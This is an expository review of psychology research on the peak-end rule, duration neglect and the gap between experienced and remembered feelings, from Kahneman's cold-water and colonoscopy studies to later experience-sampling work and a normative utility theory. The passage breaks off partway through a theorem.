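# Stability of Elicited Human Preferences Across the Time at Which They Are Measured

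## Experiments on short pleasant and painful episodes

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several co-workers began comparing how people felt during an episode with how they judged it afterwards. Participants watched films, underwent medical examinations or held a hand in cold water. During the episode, each person reported how good or bad the moment felt (instant utility). Afterwards, the same person judged the episode as a whole (remembered utility) or chose which of two episodes to repeat.

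*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) compares two models of how people judge a whole episode from its moments. Under temporal integration, people add the moments up, so the judgment corresponds to the area under a curve of feeling plotted against time. In the paper's example, anyone who agrees that nine painful daily injections are worse than seven by the pain of the eighth and ninth has accepted an additive measure. Under weighted averaging, the moments carry weights that sum to one however long the episode lasts, and most moments may carry no weight at all. Adding pain to an episode always worsens the judgment under temporal integration, but can improve it under weighted averaging if the added pain is milder than what came before. Such an improvement would violate temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding a painful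 period cannot make an episode better.

An earlier study by Varey and Kahneman had already suggested that people average moments of discomfort rather than add them up. Participants read series of discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes during something unpleasant, such as loud drilling. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 less aversive than 2-5-8, although it includes five more minutes of discomfort. The longer series has a higher total (19 versus 15) but a lower average of its worst and last ratings (6 versus 8). Across all the series, the worst and last ratings together accounted for 94% of the variance in the judgments, and duration added 3%. However, the participants were judging written ratings and had not experienced the discomfort themselves.

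### How much length counts in a verdict

Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 Berkeley students 16 short, plotless film clips, ranging from penguins diving off a glacier to a medical film of an amputation. Twelve of the clips, half pleasant and half aversive, came in a short version of roughly half a minute and a long version of roughly a minute and a half. Each student saw six of these in the short version and six in the long. While watching, the students moved a knob that lit a row of coloured lights, green for positive feelings and red for negative, and a computer logged the position every second. After each clip, they marked on a line how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

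Within each student's answers, the sum of the ratings for a film's most intense moment and its last ten seconds predicted the overall verdict well, with correlations averaging .78 for pleasant films and .69 for aversive ones. The film's length correlated .13 and .25 with the verdict, and these correlations fell to .06 and −.02 when Fredrickson and Kahneman held the peak and the end constant. The close fit between the verdict and the average of peak and end is now called the peak-end rule, and the near-absence of a separate effect of length is called duration neglect.

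The .25 for aversive films can be explained by viewers feeling worse as these films went on, so that the long versions ended on a worse moment and viewers rated them worse overall. For a pleasant clip of waves breaking on a beach, the students' ratings stayed positive to the end, yet the long version scored 45 out of 100 and the short one 51. A long clip of a puppy also scored slightly lower than its short version. With 16 viewers per version, neither difference means much alone, but under an adding rule the long versions should have scored higher.

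The evidence for the exact peak-end formula is weaker than the evidence that length has little effect. Each correlation is based on six films per person. In the aversive films, the peak and the end correlated at .91, so the experiment could hardly have separated their effects. The peak alone also predicted people's overall judgments of these films better than the peak and end together.

A second experiment, with 96 students and no lights, varied when students learned that they would rank the clips. All of them ranked the clips at the end of the session by how well each would serve in a pleasant or an unpleasant videotape for future viewers, but half knew about the ranking before they started watching and half learned of it only afterwards. For aversive films, the correlation between length and ranking was .24 in the forewarned group and .12 in the other. Fredrickson and Kahneman had predicted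 this difference, but it was only marginally significant. Rankings made from memory agreed well with the first experiment's ratings for aversive clips (.86) but, unexpectedly, much less well for pleasant ones (.48). Clips of puppies and penguins ranked higher from memory, while those of waves and a flight over Africa ranked lower. Fredrickson and Kahneman guess that people who had not been evaluating the films as they watched later rebuilt their enjoyment from the idea of each one, which would favor a film about puppies even if it was tedious to watch.

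Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) ran a harder test with hospital patients. They followed 154 patients through a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, and 133 through lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The colonoscopy patients reported their pain every 60 seconds. Their examinations lasted from 4 minutes to over an hour, with a mean of 23 minutes, a range wide enough for an effect of duration to show. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997), which reviews this series of experiments, reports that the patients' later ratings of total pain correlated .67 with the average of the peak pain and the pain at the end, and .03 with duration.

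Reporting pain every minute does not seem to have produced this pattern. For 53 patients, an observer estimated the pain instead, and the peak-end average of the observer's estimates correlated .71 with what the patients said later. Doctors' answers about whether the patient should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to the length of the procedure (a correlation of .05).

Sedation is a more serious worry. Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000), *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*, sets out where the three agreed and disagreed. Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein, who doubted that duration neglect was as general as Kahneman had suggested, pointed out that only 17% of the patients had received no drugs, and that sedatives of this kind can disturb the sense of time. Kahneman replied that the worst pain still averaged 7.7 out of 10,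 that prompting patients every minute gave them a fair reminder of passing time, and that the few unsedated patients showed no effect of duration either. He also reported a result missing from the original publication. About a month after the procedure, 89 patients said whether they would prefer a colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray in future, and their preference correlated .01 with how long the colonoscopy had lasted. Peak and end pain did little better, explaining under 4% of the variance in the choice.

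### Choosing the longer pain

Rating an experience has no consequences for the person who rates it. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment in which people made a choice they expected to be carried out. The participants were 32 male students at the University of California, who were told to expect three immersions of a hand in cold water. In the short trial, the student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly let the water warm by about one degree, which left it still unpleasant. Half the students had the short trial first. The students spent seven minutes on a personality questionnaire after each trial, and then chose which of the two trials they would like to repeat.

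Twenty-two of the 32 students (69%) chose the long trial, which nobody trying to minimise pain would have done. The students had also used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14 throughout, and their ratings at 60 seconds were nearly the same in the two trials (8.44 and 8.34). Their choices varied with how much relief they felt in the last half-minute, as the water warmed. Of the 21 who reported that the pain fell by two points or more, 17 chose the long trial. Five of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, also chose it.

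The 21 participants' published average pain was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90 seconds. For a rough calculation, we can assume that their pain was constant for the first minute and then fell in a straight line.

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Pain over the first 60 seconds | 8.5 × 60 = 510 | 8.5 × 60 = 510 |
| Pain over the last 30 seconds | none | (8.5 + 4.4) ÷ 2 × 30 = 193.5 |
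| Total pain | 510 | 703.5 |
| Worst moment | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Last moment | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Peak-end average | 8.5 | 6.45 |

The long trial has 38% more total pain than the short one but a 24% lower peak-end average, so the choice between them depends on which measure is used. Pain in cold water probably builds over the first minute rather than starting at 8.5, but that would lower both totals equally and leave the gap at 193.5. For the eleven students whose pain stayed level, peak and end were about the same in both trials, so under the peak-end rule they should have been nearly indifferent, and they split six to five. Kahneman and colleagues had predicted only that people would prefer the long trial, and they offered this explanation after seeing the data.

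The researchers worried that the dial might draw attention to the worst and last moments, so they repeated the experiment without it. Of 37 new participants, 24 chose the long trial. Across both experiments, 46 of 69 participants chose it. The samples were small, and a third of the participants chose the short trial.

Students who paid no attention or could not tell the trials apart would have chosen at random, and their choices would have divided about evenly whether or not the pain had eased. That fits the eleven students well enough but not the other 21. The experimenters also asked the question in two forms, one about the third trial that day and one about returning the next day for pay, and replaced two students whose answers conflicted. The result therefore describes people whose preference stayed the same at least while they answered a questionnaire.

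After choosing, the students compared the two trials. On average, they said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its coldest. Both judgments must be wrong, because the long trial contained the short one. The students' choices correlated strongly with their comparison of overall discomfort (.80) but only weakly with which trial they thought had lasted longer (.16).

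People could make the cold-water choices even if duration matters to them, as Ariely and Loewenstein (2000) showed in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?* Someone might score an episode by summing the pain at every moment, then adding the size of a final rise or subtracting the size of a final fall. The series 2-5-8 sums to 15 and ends with a rise of 3, for a score of 18. The series 2-5-8-4 sums to 19 and ends with a fall of 4, for a score of 15. This person gives full weight to every minute and still prefers the longer series. Kahneman accepted the point in the joint article. The cold-water choices show only that people do not judge episodes solely by adding up moments. To show that length itself carries little weight, researchers have to vary length and look for an effect, as they did with the films and the colonoscopies.

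Charles Schreiber and Kahneman studied both choices and ratings of unpleasant sounds. In one pair, people heard ten seconds of noise at 78 decibels, and then the same ten seconds followed by four more at 66 decibels. In pairs of this kind, they preferred to hear the longer sound again, and the preference did not fade over a series of ten decisions, five of which compared a longer sound with a shorter one. But listeners did not neglect duration. As Ariely and Loewenstein point out, they rated longer sounds as worse, even after allowing for the peak and the end. The effect was additive, in that extra seconds made a sound worse by about the same amount whether it was loud or soft. If listeners had been adding up the unpleasantness of each moment, ten extra seconds would have made a very loud noise worse by much more than a faint one. Schreiber and Kahneman suggested that length was hard to overlook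 because people heard many sounds of different lengths in a row.

### A colonoscopy made longer on purpose

If a milder ending improves the memory of a painful procedure, doctors could supply one. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested this on 682 patients in a randomised trial. For half of them, once the examination was over, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. This was uncomfortable but usually hurt less than what had come before. The staff opened the envelope with the patient's assignment only at the final stage of the procedure, so that they could not treat the two groups differently earlier on, and they never told patients which group they were in. (Whether doctors may lengthen a procedure for the sake of a better memory is a separate, ethical question.)

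The ending was milder in the lengthened group, with an average pain of 1.7 over the last three minutes, against 2.5 in the ordinary group. Patients in the lengthened group also remembered the procedure as less unpleasant overall, at 4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-point scale. When patients ranked it among other bad experiences, such as two days in bed with flu, 8% of the lengthened group ranked colonoscopy as the worst, against 14% of the ordinary group. These differences are modest but unlikely to be due to chance. They are stronger evidence about endings than about length, because the average duration of the procedure differed by only about a minute between the groups.

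It is much less certain that the better memory changed what people later did. Redelmeier and colleagues used billing records to trace repeat colonoscopies over a median of 5.3 years. In the lengthened group 53% returned, compared with 48% in the ordinary group, a difference that chance could easily produce. After adjustment for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and its findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher in the lengthened group (confidence interval 2% to 96%). There is a case for adjusting, because the ordinary group happened to contain more people with a previous colonoscopy (47% against 41%) and more with an abnormal finding (54% against 46%), and both make a return more likely. Still, a result that appears only after adjustment and only just excludes zero is weak evidence that memory affected behaviour. Returning is also a poor measure of preference, since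 some patients did not need a second examination and others had little choice about it.

Among the several hundred patients in the trial, the average of all the pain ratings predicted remembered pain best (a correlation of .56), ahead of the peak (.44) and the final three minutes (.33). Part of this advantage may be statistical, because an average over some 27 readings contains less response noise (variation in answers that reflects no change in what the person feels or wants) than a single reading. Even so, the peak and the end seem less distinctive than the earlier experiments on the peak-end rule suggested. The evidence for duration neglect was stronger. The length of the procedure correlated only .10 with remembered pain, although longer examinations were no gentler per minute and so generally involved more pain in total.

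### Why people leave out a duration they know

People in these experiments mostly remembered how long the episodes lasted. The film viewers judged the long clips to be about twice as long as the short ones. Most of the cold-water students could say which trial had been longer, although six got it backwards and nine noticed no difference. One student muttered, when he compared the durations, that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

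Kahneman's explanation is that people judge an episode by the feeling attached to a representative moment. The 1997 review by Kahneman and colleagues describes this moment as closer to a collage than to an accurate memory of any one instant. It combines a few striking points, including the worst and the last. Because a moment has no length, duration does not affect the judgment unless something prompts people to consider it. On this account, people know how long the episode lasted, and think duration is important when asked, but do not use it. The 1993 papers call this an attentional phenomenon.

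When people see the pain profiles of a long and a short trial side by side on paper, they almost always choose the short one. When similar people judge such profiles one at a time, most give the better score to the longer profile with the milder end. Seeing the profiles together makes it obvious that the long trial is the short one plus extra pain, which nobody wants. The students in the cold-water experiment had been through both trials but never compared them in this way. Kahneman and his co-workers also doubted that any student, offered a dry towel at the 60-second mark, would have chosen another half-minute in slowly warming water instead.

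Other methods can also draw people's attention to time. Ariely and Loewenstein cite an experiment by Rinot and Zakay in which people rated annoying sounds. Those who also estimated how long each sound lasted gave duration more weight in their ratings. In Ariely's work with heat and pressure on the skin, duration did not affect ratings of constant pain but did affect ratings of pain that rose and fell.

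Ariely and Loewenstein, however, suggest that people may be answering a different question from the one the experimenter had in mind, rather than neglecting how long the episode lasted. Someone who asks a colleague about a trip to the Grand Canyon wants to know what it is like there. A traveller who answered "wonderful" because two weeks of fairly nice days add up to a lot of pleasure would mislead the questioner. Similarly, a patient asked how painful an examination was may properly describe its typical or worst moment.

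This objection has less force against choices, such as the one the cold-water students made. But Ariely and Loewenstein's example shows that those choices could come from a liking for improvement, without any neglect of time. This makes two other studies important, because people in them gave something closer to a choice and duration still had little influence. In one, students ranked films for a videotape. In the other, patients said whether they would prefer a colonoscopy or an X-ray a month later. The two sides interpret both studies differently in the joint article. Ariely and Loewenstein suggest that students ranking the clips may have assumed the researchers would set the lengths themselves. Kahneman calls this strained, since the students had no idea that other lengths existed, and his argument seems stronger. Ariely and Loewenstein have a better case against the X-ray question: it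 was hypothetical, it came after a rating question that may have influenced the answer, and it compared colonoscopy with a test most patients had probably never had.

These results don't require the person to have changed. A student who reported 8.5 on the dial, and less than twenty minutes later chose the longer version of that trial, had the same dislike of cold water throughout. The dial recorded discomfort at one moment, while the later question required a judgment about a minute or more of it, and people appear to make that judgment without adding up the discomfort from each moment.

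### Short, passive and uniform episodes

All these experiments used short episodes that people experienced passively, and none of the episodes mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge this in the 1997 review and say the exact pattern may be specific to such situations. Later studies of longer and more varied experiences have not always found the pattern.

The earlier papers name further exceptions. Kahneman and colleagues expected duration to count when an episode runs much longer or shorter than people had anticipated, and suspected that how an episode began dominates some memories. How quickly an experience gets better or worse also matters. In a study of simulated queues, people who joined a short line felt hopeful for quite a while, but when the line failed to move, their overall judgment reflected only the disappointment at the end. In labour or a daily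 commute, duration may be the main thing people remember.

Fredrickson and Kahneman were most cautious about applying their findings to longer episodes. They had studied episodes lasting seconds or minutes, but the judgments that matter most in a life concern months and years. They asked whether a long prison sentence might leave a milder memory than a short one if convicts adapt, so that each year is easier than the one before and the sentence ends on a better note. Their experiments with film clips could not settle that question.

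## Memory and experience outside the laboratory

A day or a holiday mixes good and bad moments and often has no clear ending, and people may be asked about it weeks later. Psychologists have tested the peak-end rule on many such experiences as well as on short ones. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes from this research. Peak and end together correlated .58 with people's later judgments (confidence interval .49 to .66), and the length of the experience had essentially no effect. The first moment, the least intense moment and the trend over the experience all predicted judgments less well than peak and end.

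However, the plain average of all the moments predicted people's overall judgments about as well as the peak and end did. A correlation of .58 therefore cannot show whether people follow the peak-end rule, which ignores most moments, or weight every moment equally.

An average takes no account of how long an episode lasted, so its success doesn't mean that people add up their feelings. On the rough figures for the cold-water experiment, the long trial's average pain was 7.8 (703.5 ÷ 90), against 8.5 for the short one, so a student who judged by the plain average would also have chosen the long trial. Duration neglect could therefore be real even if peaks and ends had no special weight.

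### Why overweighting is hard to show

In *Mental effort and discomfort* (Hsu, Propp and colleagues, 2018), 401 people recruited at a Canadian university kept adding numbers that appeared on a screen. The task ran for five to nine blocks, and participants rated their discomfort after each block, about once a minute. A few minutes after finishing, they rated their total discomfort. This rating correlated .84 with their worst rating during the task, .76 with their last and .86 with their average.

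People who found the task unpleasant throughout had a high peak, a high end and a high average. Verdicts would therefore correlate strongly with the peak and the end even if people weighed every minute equally. To show that these moments have extra weight, researchers have to compare people with the same average and see whether those with a higher peak or a better ending give different verdicts. These comparisons are imprecise because people with the same average tend to have similar peaks and ends too.

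The order in which predictors enter the analysis also matters. Hsu and colleagues first used peak and end to predict the verdicts, and found that the average and the opening moment added only a little. But predictors entered first get credit for whatever they share with later ones. Entering the average first is a stricter test of the peak-end rule, and several earlier studies of everyday life either had not done this or had fewer than 80 participants.

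### Four weeks of momentary reports

The largest of these studies to apply the stricter test used experience sampling, in which people report how they feel at intervals during their ordinary lives, usually by phone. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2024), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, collected 131,575 such reports from 1,889 people in three German samples and one Polish one. For four weeks, participants received four or five prompts a day, most of them at random times, and rated on a six-point scale how happy they felt. (In the Polish sample and the largest German one, they rated the latest activity or social contact of the past hour.)

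After the four weeks, everyone rated the statement "In general, I feel happy". In three of the samples, the researchers also randomly assigned each participant either to rate how happy they had felt over the past four weeks or to estimate the average of the answers they had given to the prompts.

The mean of a person's momentary reports correlated .68 with the general statement, .58 with the rating of the past four weeks and .74 with the estimated average. The published correlations allow a rough check on how much extra weight peaks and ends carried. A person's happiest moment correlated .57 with the mean. If answers to the general statement depended on the mean and on nothing else connected with the peak, the peak should have correlated .68 × .57 = .39 with those answers, but the actual figure was .48. For the last report, the same reasoning gives .43, and the actual figure was .51. Averaging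 alone would therefore produce about four-fifths of each raw correlation.

Scharbert and colleagues tested the remainder by entering the mean, the peak and the end into one regression. They did this with the peak and end defined as the happiest and last single reports, then days, then weeks. The table gives the standardised weight of each predictor, and an asterisk marks statistically significant peak and end effects.

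| Question | Width of peak and end | Mean | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In general | Moment | .52 | .13* | .14* |
| In general | Day | .44 | .19* | .14* |
| In general | Week | .41 | .17* | .13* |
| Past four weeks | Moment | .47 | .02 | .10* |
| Past four weeks | Day | .55 | −.07 | .06 |
| Past four weeks | Week | .40 | −.04 | .20* |
| Estimated average answer | Moment | .67 | .01 | .04 |
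| Estimated average answer | Day | .58 | .15* | .04 |
| Estimated average answer | Week | .49 | .21* | .05 |

Ten of the 18 effects were significant, but they were small. If two people had the same mean and the same peak, but one's last report was about one and a quarter points happier than the other's, their answers to the general statement would differ by about 0.12 on its five-point scale. Adding the single peak and end moments raised the share of variance explained from 45.7% to 48.1% for the general statement, and by less than one percentage point for the other two questions.

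The effects were most consistent for the general statement, where they are also easiest to justify. "In general" does not refer to those four weeks, so their mean is not the correct answer. Someone whose life has recently improved has good reason to give the last week extra weight.

Scharbert and colleagues conclude that peaks and ends have stronger effects when they cover longer periods. This holds for the estimated average, where only the best day and the best week mattered, but not for the general statement, where the best and last weeks improved the prediction by about half as much as the best and last moments. The researchers also note that the pattern may be partly a statistical artefact. For someone who answered every prompt in the student samples, a peak moment is one of the 140 reports that make up the mean, while a peak week is 35 of them. Single moments are also a crude measure,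 because the average peak was 5.5 on a scale that stops at 6, so the happiest moment hardly distinguishes one person from another. However, one choice in the analysis favoured the peak-end rule, since the researchers had planned to try two definitions of the peak, the happiest report and the most extreme one, and to concentrate on whichever predicted better.

The end effects have at least two possible explanations besides people giving last moments special weight. Participants answered the final questions soon after their last reports, so a good mood that day could have raised both. This would be response noise, since a different mood the next day would have produced a different answer. The last report may also be a proxy for a trend across a person's reports. When Scharbert and colleagues added each person's trend to the analysis, the end effects shrank slightly and the one for the past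 four weeks fell just short of significance, though the trend did not improve the prediction. Experiments on endings have reproduced the usual effect but found evidence that other processes contribute to it, so an event does not seem to gain weight simply by coming last.

The pattern also differed by feeling. Answers about anxiety depended more on the peak than on the end, and answers about stress showed no end effect.

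### When a wider question gets a stronger answer

People in the same study remembered more happiness, anxiety and stress over the four weeks than they had reported at the time. Remembered happiness was about a third of a standard deviation above the mean of their momentary reports, and remembered anxiety and stress were each over one standard deviation above theirs. Researchers call this difference the memory-experience gap, and many have taken it as evidence that memory exaggerates.

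Anvari, Moeck and colleagues (2024), in *The "Memory-Experience Gap" for Affect Does Not Reflect a General Memory Bias*, argue that the gap arises because the questions cover different timeframes. A momentary report covers a moment and a later rating covers a week or a month, so the two differ in timeframe as well as in their reliance on memory. To separate these differences, the researchers followed 399 people online for a week. Ratings of the whole week were higher than the average of the daily ratings, for both pleasant and unpleasant feelings, which reproduced the usual gap. But at the end of the week participants also rated each day again from memory, which kept the timeframe the same, and these ratings were lower than the ones they had given on the day.

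The results of Scharbert and colleagues fit this account, although they did not design their study to test it. Participants were randomly assigned either to rate the past four weeks as a whole or to estimate their average answer over that period. For anxiety, the gap was 1.20 standard deviations with the broad question and 0.67 with the estimate. For stress, it fell from 1.13 to 0.46. Both groups were looking back over the same length of time, so a difference in memory cannot explain the smaller gaps. People who rate how anxious they were over a month may be reporting how anxious they got at times, while people who estimate an average have to count the calm hours too.

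At least part of the gap therefore exists because the two questions measured different things. Anvari and colleagues caution that their result comes from a convenience sample and needs testing with other designs.

### Whole days, holidays and complicated films

Experience sampling interrupts people many times a day. In day reconstruction, a less disruptive method that Kahneman and several co-workers published in 2004, people divide the previous day into episodes, such as a commute or a meal, and describe how they felt during each. In *Evaluating multiepisode events*, Miron-Shatz (2009) used this method with 810 people in the United States, 820 in France and 805 in Denmark. She averaged the episodes, weighting each by its length, so that three hours at work counted three times as much as an hour at lunch.

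This duration-weighted average predicted how people judged the day better than any other measure. How the day ended made no difference. Awful moments that participants reported had some influence on their judgment beyond the average, and wonderful ones occasionally did too, more so when the judgment was comparative.

Because everyone judged a single day, the result provides little evidence about whether people neglect the length of a whole experience. Day reconstruction may also favour the average, since both the episode ratings and the judgement of the day come from memory, and people who have just reviewed their day episode by episode have its ordinary hours fresh in mind. The absence of an end effect is harder to attribute to the method. Miron-Shatz suggests that days may be unusual because, unlike many events, they have no single content or purpose, so the last part of a day doesn't complete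 anything.

Kemp, Burt and Furneaux (2008), in *A test of the peak-end rule with extended autobiographical events*, had 49 students text each day of a holiday to say how happy they had been over the past 24 hours. The holidays lasted a week on average, and their length had no effect on how happy the students later remembered being. Several summaries of the daily ratings predicted remembered happiness reasonably well, and the peak-end rule did not stand out among them.

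The students could not recall how their happiness had changed from day to day, so they probably did not judge the holiday by averaging its days, even where the average predicted their judgments well. A cheerful person has happier days than a gloomy one and will also say the holiday was happy without recalling any particular moment. Most studies outside the laboratory compare people with one another, so they cannot easily distinguish people who average remembered moments from people who know roughly how happy they tend to be. Fredrickson and Kahneman's film experiment avoided this problem by comparing each student's answers about different films.

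The complexity of an experience might explain why the peak-end rule does better in some studies than in others. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes. Two scientists greet the viewer, a newly conscious android, with delight, but one then attacks the other and moves to erase the viewer's mind. The students retold the story, rated the film overall, and then rated each part of their retelling, which had about eleven parts on average. The rating of the most positive part explained 42% of the variance in how pleasant they found the film overall, and the average rating of the parts explained 29%. The rating of the end, which most students found unpleasant, did not significantly predict the overall rating.

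Peak and end predicted overall judgments much better in a short, uniform task. In *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* (Xie and Li, 2026), 32 students learned four or eight words in a phone app, a task meant to take between one and a half and just over three minutes. Their overall judgments correlated .76 with the average of peak and end and only .31 with the mean of all their ratings. Both studies are small, and participants in both rated the separate parts afterwards. Strijbosch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly compare a simple episode with a complex one, so the effect of complexity remains a plausible guess.

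### Gifts that should have spoiled each other

Researchers have also tested the peak-end rule on pleasant experiences. In a study by Do, Rupert and Wolford, children at Halloween were less satisfied with a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum than with the chocolate bar alone. The rule predicts this because the gum makes the ending worse. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, thought the original samples were too small and ran three similar experiments, with 988 people in the final analyses.

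The first included 560 people aged 2 to 97, who rated their satisfaction on a seven-point scale. A Mars bar alone scored 5.72 and a lollipop alone 4.53. A Mars bar followed by a lollipop scored 5.76, where an average of peak and end would have been about 5.1. Mah and Bernstein calculated that the ratings favoured the absence of a peak-end effect by 12 to 1. The ratings don't fit a sum of the gifts' values either, since the two sweets together scored about the same as the Mars bar alone. People seem to have rated the better gift and largely ignored the other.

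The second experiment, with 203 students, also found no difference, whether the sweets came at the start or the end of a longer session. The third used toys, and its results were less clear. Children aged 8 to 15 rated a set of magnetic rocks 6.04 and the same rocks followed by a wooden craft stick 5.50. The peak-end rule predicts a lower rating when the stick comes last, but chance could have produced this difference. The rating was also just as low (5.46) when the stick came first and the rocks last, which the rule cannot explain. The combined evidence from the three experiments favoured no effect by about 8 to 1.

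These results count against the Halloween finding more than against the peak-end rule as a theory of memory. The participants rated the gifts immediately after receiving them, without eating them or playing with them, so there was almost no duration to neglect and very little to remember.

### How the verdict changes with delay

Most tests of the peak-end rule collect people's judgements within minutes of the experience, whereas people usually talk about a holiday, or book the next one, weeks or months later. Psychologists expect the basis of these judgements to change over that time. Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore proposed in 2002 that people answer from memories of the particular episode while they can retrieve them, and rely increasingly on general beliefs as the details fade. For example, a traveller who has forgotten the details of a seaside holiday might judge it by their general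 belief that they enjoy the seaside.

In two experiments, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Hedonic Evaluation over Short and Long Retention Intervals*, found that peak and end feelings shaped people's verdicts after a short delay but not after a long one. They concluded that the boundary probably lies between three and seven weeks. As Strijbosch and colleagues describe the work, holidaymakers gave their verdicts the day after returning, three weeks later and seven weeks later, and peak and end feelings predicted only the first two verdicts. Their influence could therefore have faded at any point between the second and third verdicts, either gradually or all at once.

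After a long delay, people in these experiments still drew on specific memories as well as general knowledge. Someone asked in the second month may still remember the best afternoon of a holiday, but that memory no longer determines their answer.

The students who watched the virtual-reality film returned about nine days later. By then, the average of their ratings accounted for 46% of the variance in their verdicts, up from 29%, while the share for the most positive moment had dropped from 42% to 24%. Strijbosch and colleagues conclude that peaks lose their influence with time, and sooner for a short film than for a holiday. However, between the two verdicts, the students had rated every part of the film and watched it again with the experimenter to time each part. This could also explain the change, since it may have drawn their attention to the duller stretches. The percentages are also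 imprecise because there were only 40 students.

In *Memorable meals*, Villinger, Wahl and colleagues (2021) had 103 people, nearly all students, rate every meal and snack for eight days on a scale from 0 to 100, and then asked how much they had enjoyed their food over the whole period. The least enjoyable meal predicted the answer about as strongly four weeks later as it did straight after the eight days, with standardised weights of .39 and .41 respectively. The best meal and the last meal did not predict it at either time.

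This fits the three-to-seven-week range, since four weeks may still fall on the short side of the boundary. The result is weaker evidence that people overweight bad meals, because the analysis accounted for how much each person generally enjoyed eating but not for the average rating of their meals. The worst meal's rating may partly reflect that average. Ratings of the best meals were unlikely to predict anything, because nearly everyone rated their best meal close to 100.

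The average answer did change. Participants had rated their meals at 80.4 on average. Immediately after the eight days, they remembered an average of 75.4, although Villinger and colleagues had expected memory to exaggerate enjoyment. Four weeks later the average was 79.3, no longer reliably different from the original ratings. Individual memories were still inaccurate, however. Fifty-one people remembered about ten points less enjoyment than they had reported and 52 remembered about seven points more, so the errors largely cancelled out in the average.

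None of these shifts requires a change in what people like. A person can want seaside holidays just as much in the second month as in the first and still give a different answer, because they are drawing on different memories and beliefs. Researchers can take this into account only if they know the delay, and Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, observe that field studies of patients typically do not report it. The shift with time does not always occur. Li and colleagues cite research on holidays of 2 to 16 days in which the average daily rating was the best predictor both immediately and a month later.

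### Which laboratory findings hold up

Duration neglect has held up best. In the meta-analysis, an experience's length had almost no effect on how people remembered it, and Kemp and colleagues found no effect for holidays. Hsu and colleagues randomly assigned the length of their adding task, so that more willing people could not choose longer sessions, and length correlated −.03 with remembered discomfort. Many of the everyday studies cannot test duration neglect because all their participants judged a period of the same length.

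The peak-end formula has held up less well. Depending on the study, people's overall judgments followed the worst meal, the happiest week, the last week or the average, and the pattern for the same four weeks changed with the question asked. The formula is most likely to hold for a short, uniform episode judged within minutes.

Memory and experience clearly diverge, but the size of the gap is uncertain. In the study by Scharbert and colleagues, even among people who tried to estimate their own average answer, the true average explained only 55% of the variance in the estimates. Some of the remaining variance must be response noise, because each person made the estimate once, on a six-point scale.

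## Whether a remembered verdict can be mistaken

A remembered verdict can differ from both the sum and the average of a person's momentary reports without being wrong, since the person may not have been trying to report either. Calling it a mistake requires an account of what the correct verdict would have been. Kahneman and colleagues offered one in their 1997 review, which sets out, alongside the experiments, a normative theory of how people should evaluate an episode.

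The review opens with an imaginary patient who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters. One shocks him when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. An economist who infers utility only from choices (decision utility) would have to call the two equally good for him, although he gasps and pulls back his hand whenever he uses the faulty one.

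The example makes it plausible that choices can fail to reflect experience. But a shock lasts only an instant, and most outcomes people care about last longer. To compare longer outcomes, Kahneman and colleagues needed a rule for combining the instant utility of many moments into one total.

### From moments to a total

The theory describes an episode by its utility profile, f, which gives the instant utility f(t) at each time t. Pleasure is positive, pain is negative and zero is neutral. The expression f & g means profile f followed by profile g. The symbol ≽ means "has at least as much total utility as", ≻ means "has more than" and ~ means "has the same as".

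| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adding a neutral period changes nothing | f & n ~ f and n & f ~ f, where n(t) = 0 throughout |
| 2 | Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total | If f(t) ≥ g(t) at every t, then f ≽ g |
| 3 | Replacing one part with a better part improves the whole | If f ≻ g, then f & h ≻ g & h and h & f ≻ h & g |
| 4 | Equal increases over equal times leave the ranking alone (cardinal measurement) | If f ≽ g, then f′ ≽ g′, where f′ and g′ add the same constant to f and g for the same length of time |

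Axiom 1 excludes the peak-end rule. On the rough figures for the short cold-water trial, adding one neutral minute at the end would cut the peak-end average from 8.5 to 4.25. The axiom also excludes the plain average and Ariely and Loewenstein's rule, which sums the moments and then adjusts for a final rise or fall. Under their rule, adding a neutral ending would cut the score of the discomfort series 2-5-8 from 18 to 7.

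A good reason to accept Axiom 1 is that rules that break it make the badness of a pain depend on where someone decides the episode stopped. For example, if the questionnaire that followed each cold-water trial counts as part of the episode, both trials end with the same roughly neutral experience, and the peak-end rule stops ranking the longer trial as less bad.

Under Axiom 2, a pain cannot improve an episode by contrast with what follows unless the contrast makes the later moments feel better. Axiom 3 requires separability, meaning that if one Monday is better than another, it remains better whatever happens on Tuesday. Axiom 4 requires the rating scale to be evenly spaced, so that a fall in pain from 7 to 6 is worth the same as a fall from 3 to 2.

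Two theorems follow, given that total utility ranks all profiles consistently and that tiny changes in feeling never make it jump. According to Theorem 1, Axioms 1 to 3 hold if and only if there is a function v, which never decreases and has v(0) = 0, such that

f ≽ g exactly when ∫ v(f(t)) dt ≥ ∫ v(g(t)) dt.

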